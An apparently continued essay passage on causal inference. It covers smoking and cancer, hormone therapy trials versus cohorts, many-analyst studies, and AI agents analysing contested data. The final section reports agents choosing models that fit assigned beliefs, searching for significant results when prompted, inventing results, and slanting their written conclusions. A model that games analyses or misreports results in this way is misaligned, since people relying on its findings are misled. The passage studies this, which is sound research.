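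A population's genes also cannot change enough in 25 years to raise its lung cancer deaths fifteenfold. Doll and Hill admitted that deaths had risen much faster than tobacco consumption, and they thought better diagnosis might explain part of the difference. The trends were still strong evidence against a purely genetic explanation.

Experiments on animals avoided the problem of confounding. StatsChat mentions beagles at Duke University that developed cancer after researchers made them smoke. It adds that studies of twins and of measured genes, done much later, found genetic differences too small to explain the association. Dogs' lungs may respond differently from people's, and doctors who fill in questionnaires may differ from other people, but these weaknesses are unrelated, so a defender of the genetic explanation had to add a new auxiliary assumption for each kind of evidence. In McMullin's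 terms, the dispute ended in a resolution, although the cigarette companies went on denying the result.

### Hormones and the heart

Hormone therapy relieves hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause by replacing some of the estrogen that women's bodies stop making. Women who still have a uterus usually take a progestin as well, because estrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining. By the 1990s many doctors also prescribed hormone therapy to prevent heart disease, and more than one in four American women took it, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025).

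The belief that hormones protect the heart came largely from cohort studies, especially the Nurses' Health Study, which has followed American nurses since 1976. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a critique of several well-known trials, cites a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies in which women who took estrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.84).

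In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which also ran the low-fat diet trial, reported the opposite. It had randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, after about five years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Coronary disease was 1.29 times as common in the hormone group (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), and stroke was 1.41 times as common.

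Many people concluded that confounding had misled the cohort researchers, since women who sought out hormones tended to be richer and healthier. A ratio of 0.66 has an E-value of 2.4, so a fairly strong confounder could make hormones look protective even if they had no effect. But if the true ratio was 1.29, confounding must have distorted it by a factor of 1.29 ÷ 0.66 = 1.95, which has an E-value of 3.3. Confounding that strong is harder to believe in a cohort whose members all had the same profession.

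The two kinds of study had also measured different effects. The trial compared women who started hormones with women who did not. The cohort analyses mostly compared women who were already taking hormones with women who weren't, and many of the users had started years earlier. Suppose that hormones raise the risk of a heart attack at first and that the risk then falls:

| Heart attacks per 1,000 women | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
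|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who start hormones | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Women who do not | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In a trial that follows women from the day they start hormones, there are 18 heart attacks among those taking them and 15 in the comparison group, a ratio of 1.2. In a cohort study that enrols healthy women in their third year on hormones and follows them for three years, the figures are 6 and 9, a ratio of 0.67. Both counts are correct, but the cohort study leaves out women who had heart attacks soon after starting. The lower risk in later years need not mean that hormones protect anyone. If the drugs trigger early heart attacks in the women most prone to them, the women who remain will be healthier than average.

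*Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains the conflict over hormones in this way, and an earlier trial had already shown such a pattern. In *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention*, Hulley, Grady and colleagues tested the hormones in women who already had coronary disease. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that events were 1.52 times as common in the hormone group in the first year but 0.67 times as common in the fourth and fifth. Over the whole trial, the ratio was 0.99.

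### Analysing the cohort as if it were a trial

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues tested this explanation on the Nurses' Health Study itself in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008). Their team included researchers from both the nurses' cohort and the Women's Health Initiative. They applied the trial's design to the cohort, selecting nurses who could have taken part in the trial, meaning women without heart disease who were not on hormones at the time. They divided these women by whether they then started estrogen plus progestin, and followed both groups from that point.

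The nurses filled in a questionnaire every two years, and each questionnaire could begin a new imitation trial, so a woman who did not start hormones in one trial could enter the next. Hernán and colleagues kept each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started, as the randomised trial's investigators had done. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of starting the drugs. Nobody had randomised the nurses, so the team still had to adjust for recorded differences between the groups and assume that no important ones remained.

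The table shows their results alongside rough ratios from the trial, calculated from the numbers of women and coronary cases in I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010).

| | Nurses' cohort, analysed as a trial | Women's Health Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.49 (1.05–2.12) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 1.22 (0.98–1.51) |
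| Within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.89 (0.55–1.44) |
| All other women | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.31 (1.03–1.66) |

Over the whole follow-up, the apparent protection almost vanished. The estimate rose from the earlier pooled figure of 0.66 to 0.96, which on a log scale is about three fifths of the way to the trial's 1.22. For the first two years, the cohort and the trial nearly agree. Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference to more of the nurses starting hormones soon after menopause and to their longer follow-up, which gave the early harm less weight.

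These results make it hard to argue that confounding was the main problem, but they are less decisive than they look. The confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the nurses' first two years is consistent with no effect. The team also knew the trial's result before it chose how to analyse the cohort. Other researchers have since tested the method more fairly by trying it on many trials at once.

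The nurses' study and the trial also agreed less closely on a different estimand, the effect of taking the drugs continuously. The nurses' data gave a ratio of 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49) for the whole follow-up, and a similar analysis of the trial gave 1.69 (0.98 to 2.89) for the first eight years. The intervals overlap, but intervals this wide could overlap even if the true effects were quite different.

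The Women's Health Initiative also followed a cohort of women who had chosen for themselves whether to take hormones, which allowed a separate check. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) compared that cohort with the trial. After the researchers adjusted for confounding and for the time since each woman started hormones, the two gave similar results for heart disease, although some difference remained for stroke.

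Some disagreement remains. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled studies published between 2000 and 2019, and the observational studies still showed fewer heart attacks among hormone users (0.79, interval 0.75 to 0.84). The women in the trials were older and had more existing disease than those in the observational studies.

### Age and time since menopause

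The main open question is whether hormones protect the heart in women who start them soon after menopause. Supporters of this timing hypothesis argue that estrogen helps to keep healthy arteries healthy but can do harm once deposits have built up. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* (2007) combined the Women's Health Initiative's trial of estrogen plus progestin with its trial of estrogen alone:

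| Years since menopause | Ratio for coronary disease | Extra cases per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.76 (0.50–1.16) | −6 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 (0.84–1.45) | +4 |
| 20 or more | 1.28 (1.03–1.58) | +17 |

The ratios rise in the order the hypothesis predicts. But the trend did not meet the significance threshold the investigators had set, and it was weaker when they grouped the women by age. Hormones also raised the risk of stroke by about a third, and this increase did not vary significantly with time since menopause.

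The heart data are too thin to support the claim in *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* (2008) that randomised trials have confirmed both the safety and the benefit of hormones for women under 60 who are within ten years of menopause. In the trial of estrogen plus progestin, only 65 of the roughly 5,500 women within ten years of menopause developed coronary disease, 31 on hormones and 34 on placebo.

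A larger trial could settle the question, but it would be hard to run. About 1.25 percent of the recently menopausal women on placebo developed coronary disease during the trial. Reliably detecting a 24 percent drop from that rate would take about 19,000 such women in each group, by the formula used earlier for the national diet trial. That is seven times as many as the Women's Health Initiative had.

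The drugs have also changed, and many women now use skin patches rather than the pills that the American trials tested. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* used Swedish national registers to imitate a series of trials with current products. It reports no clear change in cardiovascular disease among women who started the usual estrogen pills, with ratios between 0.93 and 1.13, and no increase among women who used patches. Women who started tibolone, a synthetic hormone, had 1.52 times the risk. The findings for the usual pills and patches are reassuring about safety, but they do not show that hormones prevent heart disease.

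### The change to American drug labels

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded to the trial by requiring a boxed warning, its most prominent type of warning, on hormone therapy. On 10 November 2025 the agency announced that it would remove the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the box. Officials cited studies suggesting that the drugs carry few risks for women who start before 60 or within ten years of menopause. The change was smaller than much of the publicity implied. Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026) explains that the warnings about heart disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on the label, and that estrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep their boxed warning about endometrial cancer.

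The agency approved the first six revised labels in February 2026, and EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports three more in October. The president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists supported the change, saying doctors should advise each woman according to her own risks and goals. JoAnn Manson, an investigator on the Women's Health Initiative and a co-author of Hernán's paper, told OPB that the boxed warning frightened everyone away and that without it people might pay more attention to how the findings differ by age and health.

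Critics objected to how the FDA decided to remove the warnings and to the claims made for the drugs. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*, notes that the agency acted on the recommendation of an expert panel it had convened in July. Opponents thought it should have asked its independent advisers to consider the change in public, according to Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, wrote that, apart from antibiotics and vaccines, perhaps no other medicine could do as much for the health of older women. He cited figures suggesting less heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. The Associated Press, in *FDA to Remove Warnings on Hormone Therapies for Menopause*, reports Manson's reply that the evidence for such broad benefits was not "as conclusive or definitive"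 as Makary had described.

Manson's position fits the trial data better. A ratio of 0.76 with an interval from 0.50 to 1.16 makes a large increase in heart disease unlikely among recently menopausal women, which supports a less alarming label for those who want relief from symptoms. But the interval is too wide to justify prescribing hormones to healthy women to protect their hearts.

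## What happens when many research teams analyse the same data

Hernán and colleagues knew what the Women's Health Initiative had found before they re-analysed the nurses' records, and the economists who reworked each other's minimum wage data also knew which result they were responding to. A many-analyst study shows how much competent people disagree when they are not responding to an earlier result. The organisers give the same data and question to many teams, who work independently and each report an estimate. Differences between the estimates therefore come from the teams' choices about whom to include, how to define the variables, which controls to add and which model to fit.

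In 1983 Leamer calculated what five imaginary researchers could conclude from the same murder rates. In many-analyst studies, real teams analyse the same data and report their conclusions. These studies capture only part of the uncertainty, because teams whose data lack an important confounder can all reach the same wrong conclusion. They are also slow and expensive to organise, and researchers have since repeated some of them with AI agents.

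### Red cards in football

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones, using the same data. The data covered the careers of 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain. For each of 146,028 player-referee pairs, it included the number of matches and red cards. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams commented on each other's methods before submitting their final analyses, but did not see each other's results until afterwards.

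The estimated odds ratios comparing players with very dark and very light skin ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If very light-skinned players received 4 red cards per 1,000 matches, a ratio of 1.31 would mean about 5.2 for very dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between darker skin and red cards, and nine did not.

The full range exaggerates the disagreement. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, had confidence intervals that reached 11 and 79, so they provided little information. The middle half of the estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39. Teams often disagreed about significance because they calculated the standard error differently. Two teams both estimated 1.28, one with an interval of 1.04 to 1.57 and the other with 0.77 to 2.13. Another team reported 1.21 with an interval of 1.20 to 1.21, which is far too narrow because the team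 did not account for the same players and referees appearing in many pairings. The county study of executions made a similar mistake.

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, some of them hard to defend. Ten teams controlled for a player's club or league, but the data listed only his current club and league, and he might have received his red cards elsewhere years earlier. One analyst noticed that these controls might explain some of the non-significant results, so the organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their analyses without them and let each team decide which version to keep. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and their colleagues' ratings of their methods each explained little of the remaining variation.

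### Whether the teams answered the same question

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl re-analysed the football data in 2021 and argued that the main problem was a vague question. Suppose that defenders receive 6 red cards per 1,000 matches and other players 3, whatever their skin tone, and that 60 percent of dark-skinned players but only 40 percent of light-skinned players are defenders. Dark-skinned players would then average 4.8 red cards and light-skinned players 4.2. The answer to the organisers' question, whether dark-skinned players were more likely to receive red cards, would be yes, even though referees were not treating them unfairly. Teams should therefore control for playing position if they want to measure discrimination, but not if they only want to describe the difference.

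Auspurg and Brüderl found both interpretations in the teams' reports. They also found teams that had looked for the variables that best predicted red cards, and others that had tried unusual methods because they were part of a crowd. Auspurg and Brüderl then chose one estimand, the direct effect of skin tone on a referee's decision, and ran 486 models they considered reasonable for it. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams.

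That comparison makes their argument look stronger than it is, because the two extreme estimates raise the teams' standard deviation from about 0.18 to 0.45. Auspurg and Brüderl were sure that ten of the teams had studied discrimination, and the standard deviation among those ten was 0.10. A clearer question might therefore have removed almost half of the spread that remains without the extreme estimates, although this is a rough guide because they classified the teams after the results were known. Their 486 models also left out the coding mistakes and differences in data preparation that real teams would still have introduced.

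They did not claim that their narrow range was correct. An unrecorded factor with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would have made their estimate statistically insignificant. The exact number of minutes each man played could be such a factor. They thought that better data would probably show no discrimination.

### Immigration and support for social policy

A larger study produced even less agreement. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. The estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

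The organisers then recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work and tested how well these decisions predicted the results. Breznau and colleagues found that the decisions left more than 95 percent of the variance unexplained. The results were not random, since each number followed from the code that produced it. The decisions may have predicted so little because the effect of each one depends on the others. Suppose one measure of immigration gives an estimate of +1 with the first of two models and −1 with the second, while another measure gives the reverse. The measure and the model together determine the estimate, but neither alone helps to predict it. With dozens of decisions, even 73 teams cover only a tiny share of the possible combinations.

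In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses instead of one. The data contained two main measures of immigration and six measures of support, covering jobs, healthcare, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Immigration could easily reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but said that their study imitated a common situation, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points can be right, since if published studies are just as vague about what they estimate, their readers face the same spread of results, but part of that spread would disappear if researchers said exactly what they were estimating.

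### Fixing the design and then the data

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) tested this directly by having 146 teams repeat the same task under tighter rules. The teams studied Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), an American programme that since 2012 has let some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children work legally. They used the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, to estimate how eligibility changed the probability that Mexican-born people of Mexican ethnicity worked at least 35 hours a week from 2013 to 2016.

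In the first stage, each team chose its own design. In the second, the organisers defined the eligible and comparison groups and told the teams to compare how employment changed in each, as in a difference-in-differences study. In the third, the teams kept that design but received data that the organisers had already cleaned by selecting the right people and turning the survey's codes into usable variables.

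The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it ignores extreme estimates. The headline version gives more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors. All figures except the sample sizes are in percentage points:

| | Free choice | Fixed design | Fixed design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range, weighted | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range, unweighted | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
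| Standard deviation, unweighted | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median estimate, unweighted | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Sample size, middle half of teams | 61,600–356,787 | 18,981–48,125 | 17,379–17,382 |

Giving the teams the same research design made their sample sizes much more alike, but their estimates spread out slightly. The middle half of the estimates moved closer together only when the teams were given identical cleaned data, and the change in variance was not statistically significant. The standard deviation did not fall at all because a few teams still reported absurd results. Using the cleaned data, one team estimated that eligibility reduced full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another estimated an increase of 65 points.

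Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute the wider spread in the second stage mainly to teams that did not follow the instructions exactly. Some included people who had arrived at age 16, although the rule was under 16, and others forgot to exclude citizens. A few confused the survey's codes for veterans and non-veterans. Between a fifth and a third of the teams defined the eligible group exactly as instructed (the paper's counts differ). Those teams tended to find larger effects, similar to those most teams found in the third stage.

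If vague questions were the main source of disagreement, the second stage should have reduced it. The result counts against the strongest version of Auspurg and Brüderl's argument but does not conclusively refute it. The DACA question already named the policy, the people, the outcome and the years, so it left less room for interpretation than the red-card question. The organisers had also accidentally left out of the first stage the rule that people must have finished high school or be veterans to be eligible, so the two stages concerned slightly different groups.

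The smaller samples also complicate the comparison, because estimates from fewer people are noisier, so small differences in whom a team includes can change its result more. The unweighted interquartile range was about five times the median standard error in the first stage, three times in the second and one and a half times in the third. By that measure agreement improved at each stage, but Huntington-Klein and Portner warn that such ratios can mislead because disagreement between researchers need not grow in proportion to standard errors.

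To agree, teams therefore seem to need both a precise estimand and the right set of records for estimating it. Journal reviewers usually examine the model closely but barely check the data cleaning. In this study, the teams submitted 333 different sets of control variables across the three stages, but the choice of controls made little difference to the estimates.

The median of many teams' estimates can also be wrong. Teams answered the same question in the second and third stages, but the median estimate rose from 3.2 to 5.0 points once the organisers prepared the data. If the organisers prepared it correctly, the typical team had previously underestimated the effect, but if they made a mistake, it affected every team and would have been hidden by the teams' closer agreement.

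All three studies could exaggerate disagreement, because organisers may choose questions on which analysts are likely to differ. To see how common such disagreement is, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample of 100 published studies and gave one claim from each to at least five analysts. Of the 504 re-analyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original study. This happened for nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies.

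The analysts in Aczel and colleagues' project had seen the original papers, which may have made them more likely to reach the published answer or to look for a different one. Even so, complete reversals like the one in the county study of executions appear to be unusual.

### Whether estimates follow researchers' views

In the DACA study, a team's estimate in one stage only weakly predicted its estimate in the next, and researchers' backgrounds did not predict their results. But the organisers did not report testing whether political views did. Borjas and Breznau (2026) tested this in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, using 1,253 estimates from 71 teams in the immigration study. The organisers of that study had asked participants beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

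On average, teams that favoured immigration estimated that it slightly increased support for social programmes (0.014), while teams that opposed it estimated a slight decrease (−0.019). After adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, Borjas and Breznau found a gap of 0.085 between the two groups (standard error 0.031), equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. Combinations of five design decisions accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Other participants, who rated the models without knowing whose they were, gave lower scores to models from teams with strong views on either side than to those from moderate teams.

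The original 2022 analysis found no such effect, but it compared teams while holding their modelling choices constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect, because researchers' views influence their estimates through those choices. The argument is correct in principle. A study of whether smoking causes cancer could similarly miss the effect if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

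Borjas and Breznau's evidence of ideological bias is much weaker than it first appeared. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the numbers but found that the way disciplines were coded excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Each of these teams was the only one in its category, as the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains. A regression with a separate effect for every category fits such a team perfectly, so the team contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding, that effect was no longer statistically significant.

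Auspurg and Brüderl also objected that the gap was small until the regression controlled for researchers' disciplines. Borjas and Breznau had defended this control by arguing that academic training may shape both a person's politics and their methods. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why differences between disciplines should have hidden most of the effect. Auspurg and Brüderl fitted 84 models, and the association was significant in only three, the original and two close variants.

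A non-significant result does not show that researchers' views had no influence. According to Heterodox Academy, about 12 percent of the teams opposed immigration, or only eight or nine, so the analysis could easily miss a real effect. It is also unclear which answer a supporter of immigration would want. As a reader of the blog post commented, some libertarians favour immigration partly because they think it might reduce support for social programmes.

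## What happens when AI agents analyse contested questions

Borjas and Breznau could not randomly assign political views to researchers, so they had to compare teams that also differed in training and experience. With AI agents, an experimenter can avoid this problem by running hundreds of copies of one language model and changing a single paragraph of the prompt, the written instructions the model receives. The copies still don't all do the same thing, because a language model's word choices are partly random.

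### One estimator, then a choice of three

*Claude Code 45*, an issue of Cunningham's newsletter (2026), describes such an experiment on the minimum wage. Cunningham gave 300 agents the same data on employment and minimum wages in the American states, along with a summary of a guide to difference-in-differences that warned against two-way fixed effects. A third of the agents received nothing else. Another third also read a short literature summary that cited four papers and concluded that minimum wages reduce employment. The rest read a summary of the same length that also cited four papers but concluded that minimum wages have no effect on employment.

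The first 150 agents, 50 from each group, had to use a method developed by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna. It makes a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each set of states that raised their minimum in the same year, then averages the results. It uses only states that have not yet had an increase as controls, which avoids the mistake in the earlier example of States A and B.

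The three groups' estimates had almost the same distribution, mainly because the agents had little left to decide. Almost all (97 percent) chose teenage employment as the outcome, and none added control variables. The method treats a minimum wage increase as a yes-or-no event, so agents could not use its size. According to Cunningham, the method also limited agents to the periods between federal increases, because a federal increase raises the floor everywhere and leaves no untreated states. That restriction was probably looser than he suggests. Agents with the negative summary covered 17.1 years on average, but his minimum wage data end in 2022 and the last federal increase was in 2009. Some agents must have used periods that included a federal increase, perhaps by counting only states above the federal minimum as treated.

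The other 150 agents could choose between this method, a similar one and two-way fixed effects. Those that had read the negative summary chose two-way fixed effects about 24 percentage points more often than the others, or roughly 12 more agents out of 50. All but four of the agents that switched also replaced the yes-or-no variable with the level of the minimum wage, which no agent in the other groups did. Their analyses covered 21.6 years on average. Almost half of their estimates were statistically significant, compared with 3 of 49 in the negative group of the first wave.

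Cunningham does not know why they switched. The papers in the negative summary had used two-way fixed effects, but so had the papers in the other summary. The results were more negative because of the longer periods and the new wage variable, both of which change the estimand. The known bias of two-way fixed effects was not the main reason, since both methods gave nearly the same estimate when he applied them to the same years.

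Suppose one state raises its minimum wage by $1 and loses 1 percent of its teenage jobs, while another raises it by $3 and loses 3 percent. An analysis that records only whether a state raised its minimum wage finds an average loss of 2 percent per increase, while one that uses the wage in dollars finds a loss of 1 percent per dollar. Both results are correct, but their units differ, so the size of the gap between the groups' average estimates is hard to interpret. The difference in the groups' choices is clearer evidence, since the agents were identical apart from what they had read.

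The summaries also affected how agents described their results. A second language model scored each written conclusion from −1 (confident that the effect was negative) to +1 (confident that it was positive). Agents with the negative summary wrote more confidently about job losses even in the first wave, when their estimates were no different from the other agents'.

### Agents with opposite beliefs

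Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for social programmes, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received the opposite. The researchers asked all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one of its 100 models to report.

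On all four questions, the agents' reported results tended to favour their assigned beliefs. The immigration agents used the survey data that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. For each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, agents that favoured immigration reported an effect on support for social programmes that was 2.0 percentage points higher, on average, than agents that opposed it. The gap among 42 human teams with a stated view was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced about 72 percent of it. That percentage is shaky because Auspurg and Brüderl's corrections leave it unclear whether the human researchers' views had any effect at all, but this doubt does not apply to the gap between the agents.

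Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any systematic link between immigration and attitudes. Even in this negative control, the two groups of agents differed by 0.8 points in the expected direction.

Searching through enough models can produce a gap like this from noise. If the true effect is zero and a researcher makes 100 independent estimates of it, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above zero and the lowest about 2.5 below. If one person reported the highest and another the lowest, their results would be about five standard errors apart. An agent's 100 models share much of the same data, so the agent has less room to choose a favourable result than it would with 100 independent estimates, but it still has some.

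### Exploration and selection

Because the agents' software logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap arose. They divided it into two parts. Exploration is the growth in the gap between the average model in round 1 and the average model in round 10. Selection is the further growth between the round 10 average and the models that agents chose to report. Suppose the two sides start level, are 4 points apart by round 10, and report results that are 10 points apart. Then:

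final gap (10) = exploration (4) + selection (6)

In the experiment, the two sides' averages were almost equal in round 1 on every question, and both exploration and selection contributed substantially to the final gap. The two effects can't be fully separated, because an agent that sees its results after each round can decide long before the final choice to drop kinds of model that produce unwelcome results.

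AI agents tended to find that immigration reduces support for social programmes when they measured it by the share of residents born abroad, and that it increases support when they measured it by the rate of new arrivals. Agents that favoured immigration had about twice the odds of using the rate of new arrivals as agents that opposed it.

Agents also interpreted similar results differently. Two of them ran nearly identical simple regressions and got small negative estimates. The agent that opposed immigration recorded this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent that favoured it attributed the estimate to unmeasured differences between countries and added country fixed effects to its next models. Either response was defensible, but adding fixed effects was a poor way to reach the preferred answer, because country fixed effects made a positive result less likely across all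 the agents' models.

The choices behind a model predicted the sign of its estimate well. Miao and colleagues trained a prediction program on the 4,392 immigration models that passed review. Given one model with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the program ranked the positive one higher 92 percent of the time. Breznau and colleagues had far less success predicting results from the human teams' decisions, perhaps because the program could use combinations of choices. But the program's task was also easier, because it predicted only the sign and was tested on models from the same agents that produced its training models, so many of the test and training models were probably similar.

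### How the reports fared under review

Of the 160 reports in the main experiment, 137 (86 percent) passed a review by a different model, GPT-5.4, and the pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each report, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Of these 40 reports, 31 were passed by a majority of their reviewers.

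These figures are weaker evidence of the reports' quality than they seem. Another AI agent had already checked each analysis and repaired the standard errors where necessary. Reviewers saw a structured summary of the reported model but not the other 99 models, so they could not detect selective reporting. They were also instructed not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same data would share, which usually include unmeasured confounding.

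The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70 percent. If it passed 86 percent of these reports, as it did overall, and the human majority passed 78 percent, two reviewers with unrelated judgments would agree this often:

0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 0.70

Miao and colleagues describe the agreement between the AI and the people as moderate, using a statistic designed for cases in which most verdicts are the same. A simpler calculation gives little sign that the two objected to the same reports.

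A reviewer can catch more problems when it sees more of the work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had an AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. The auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 runs. In pilot runs, some agents invented their results, and others recalled published findings about red cards instead of analysing the football data. Such recall could affect the analysis of any famous dispute, because the papers on both sides are probably in the model's training data.

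### Prompts that ask for confirmation

Stated beliefs look less important in the same experiment. Bertran and colleagues used three datasets: the football data, American election surveys, and a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down. They fixed the estimand for each and wrote five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, and one called it plausible. The fourth asked the agent to look for analyses within normal practice that supported the hypothesis, and the fifth openly encouraged it to search for a significant result.

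Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often they concluded that the data supported it, but asking them to find support made a large difference. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher with the most insistent prompt than with the most sceptical one for the election surveys, and 66 points higher for the randomised trial. Random assignment doesn't stop an analyst from trying different models until one gives the desired answer.

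The auditor rejected 53 and 57 percent of runs with the two confirmation-seeking prompts, compared with 21 to 23 percent of runs with the other prompts. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences but did not eliminate them.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, returned to the immigration question with two newer agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each completed the task 20 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn at random from Breznau and colleagues' study. The percentages give each team or run equal weight:

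| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fitted in total | 342 | 359 | 1,058 |
| Significant negative effect | 22.1% | 23.4% | 19.3% |
| No significant effect | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Significant positive effect | 19.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |

Most of the agents' estimates were similar to the human ones, although Claude Code rarely found a significant positive effect. For most of the individual social programmes, statistical tests could not distinguish the agents' estimates from the human teams', but with only 20 runs on each side, the tests could easily have missed moderate differences. When combining several programmes into one scale, both agents produced a narrower range of estimates than people did.

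Alizadeh and colleagues found that giving agents a prior belief changed some of their methods but had no meaningful effect on their estimates or conclusions. Explicitly prompting for confirmation substantially changed Claude Code's conclusions but changed its estimates much less, and it hardly affected Codex. The Claude Code result resembles the first wave of the minimum wage experiment, where the negative summary affected the wording of the reports but not the numbers. In both cases, a reader who checked only the agent's calculations would miss the problem.

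It is not clear why beliefs affected the agents so strongly in Miao and colleagues' experiment and so weakly in the other two. The fixed estimand in Bertran and colleagues' study does not fully explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed theirs. Their prompt is a likelier explanation. In it, they reminded agents of their perspective at the start of every round, told them to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible, and pointed out that changing the controls could change the sign of the result. They also had agents choose one model out of 100, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates from each run, which leaves much less room for selection. The experiments also used different AI models, so researchers would need to vary these features one at a time to learn how much each contributed.

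### Disagreement without any assigned belief

Agents also disagree when nobody gives them a belief. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked them whether six features of the market, including trading volume, had changed. They followed the design of an earlier study by Menkveld and colleagues, in which 164 human teams analysed trading in European futures.

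Ninety agents reported that trading volume grew by about 6.1 percent a year, and 60 reported that it fell by about 4.6 percent a year. The first group measured the dollar value of trades, and the second counted shares. Within each group, the estimates were almost identical. Dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by their price, so the gap of nearly 11 percentage points is roughly the growth in the fund's price. The two groups answered different questions, and the instruction to study "daily trading volume" did not specify which measure to use.

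The agents used fewer methods than people do. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, although some first took logarithms. According to Gao and Xiao, 58 percent of the human teams in the earlier study had instead averaged the changes from one period to the next. The comparison is rough, because only one of the six questions was the same in both studies, and the agents were asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged them to fit a trend.

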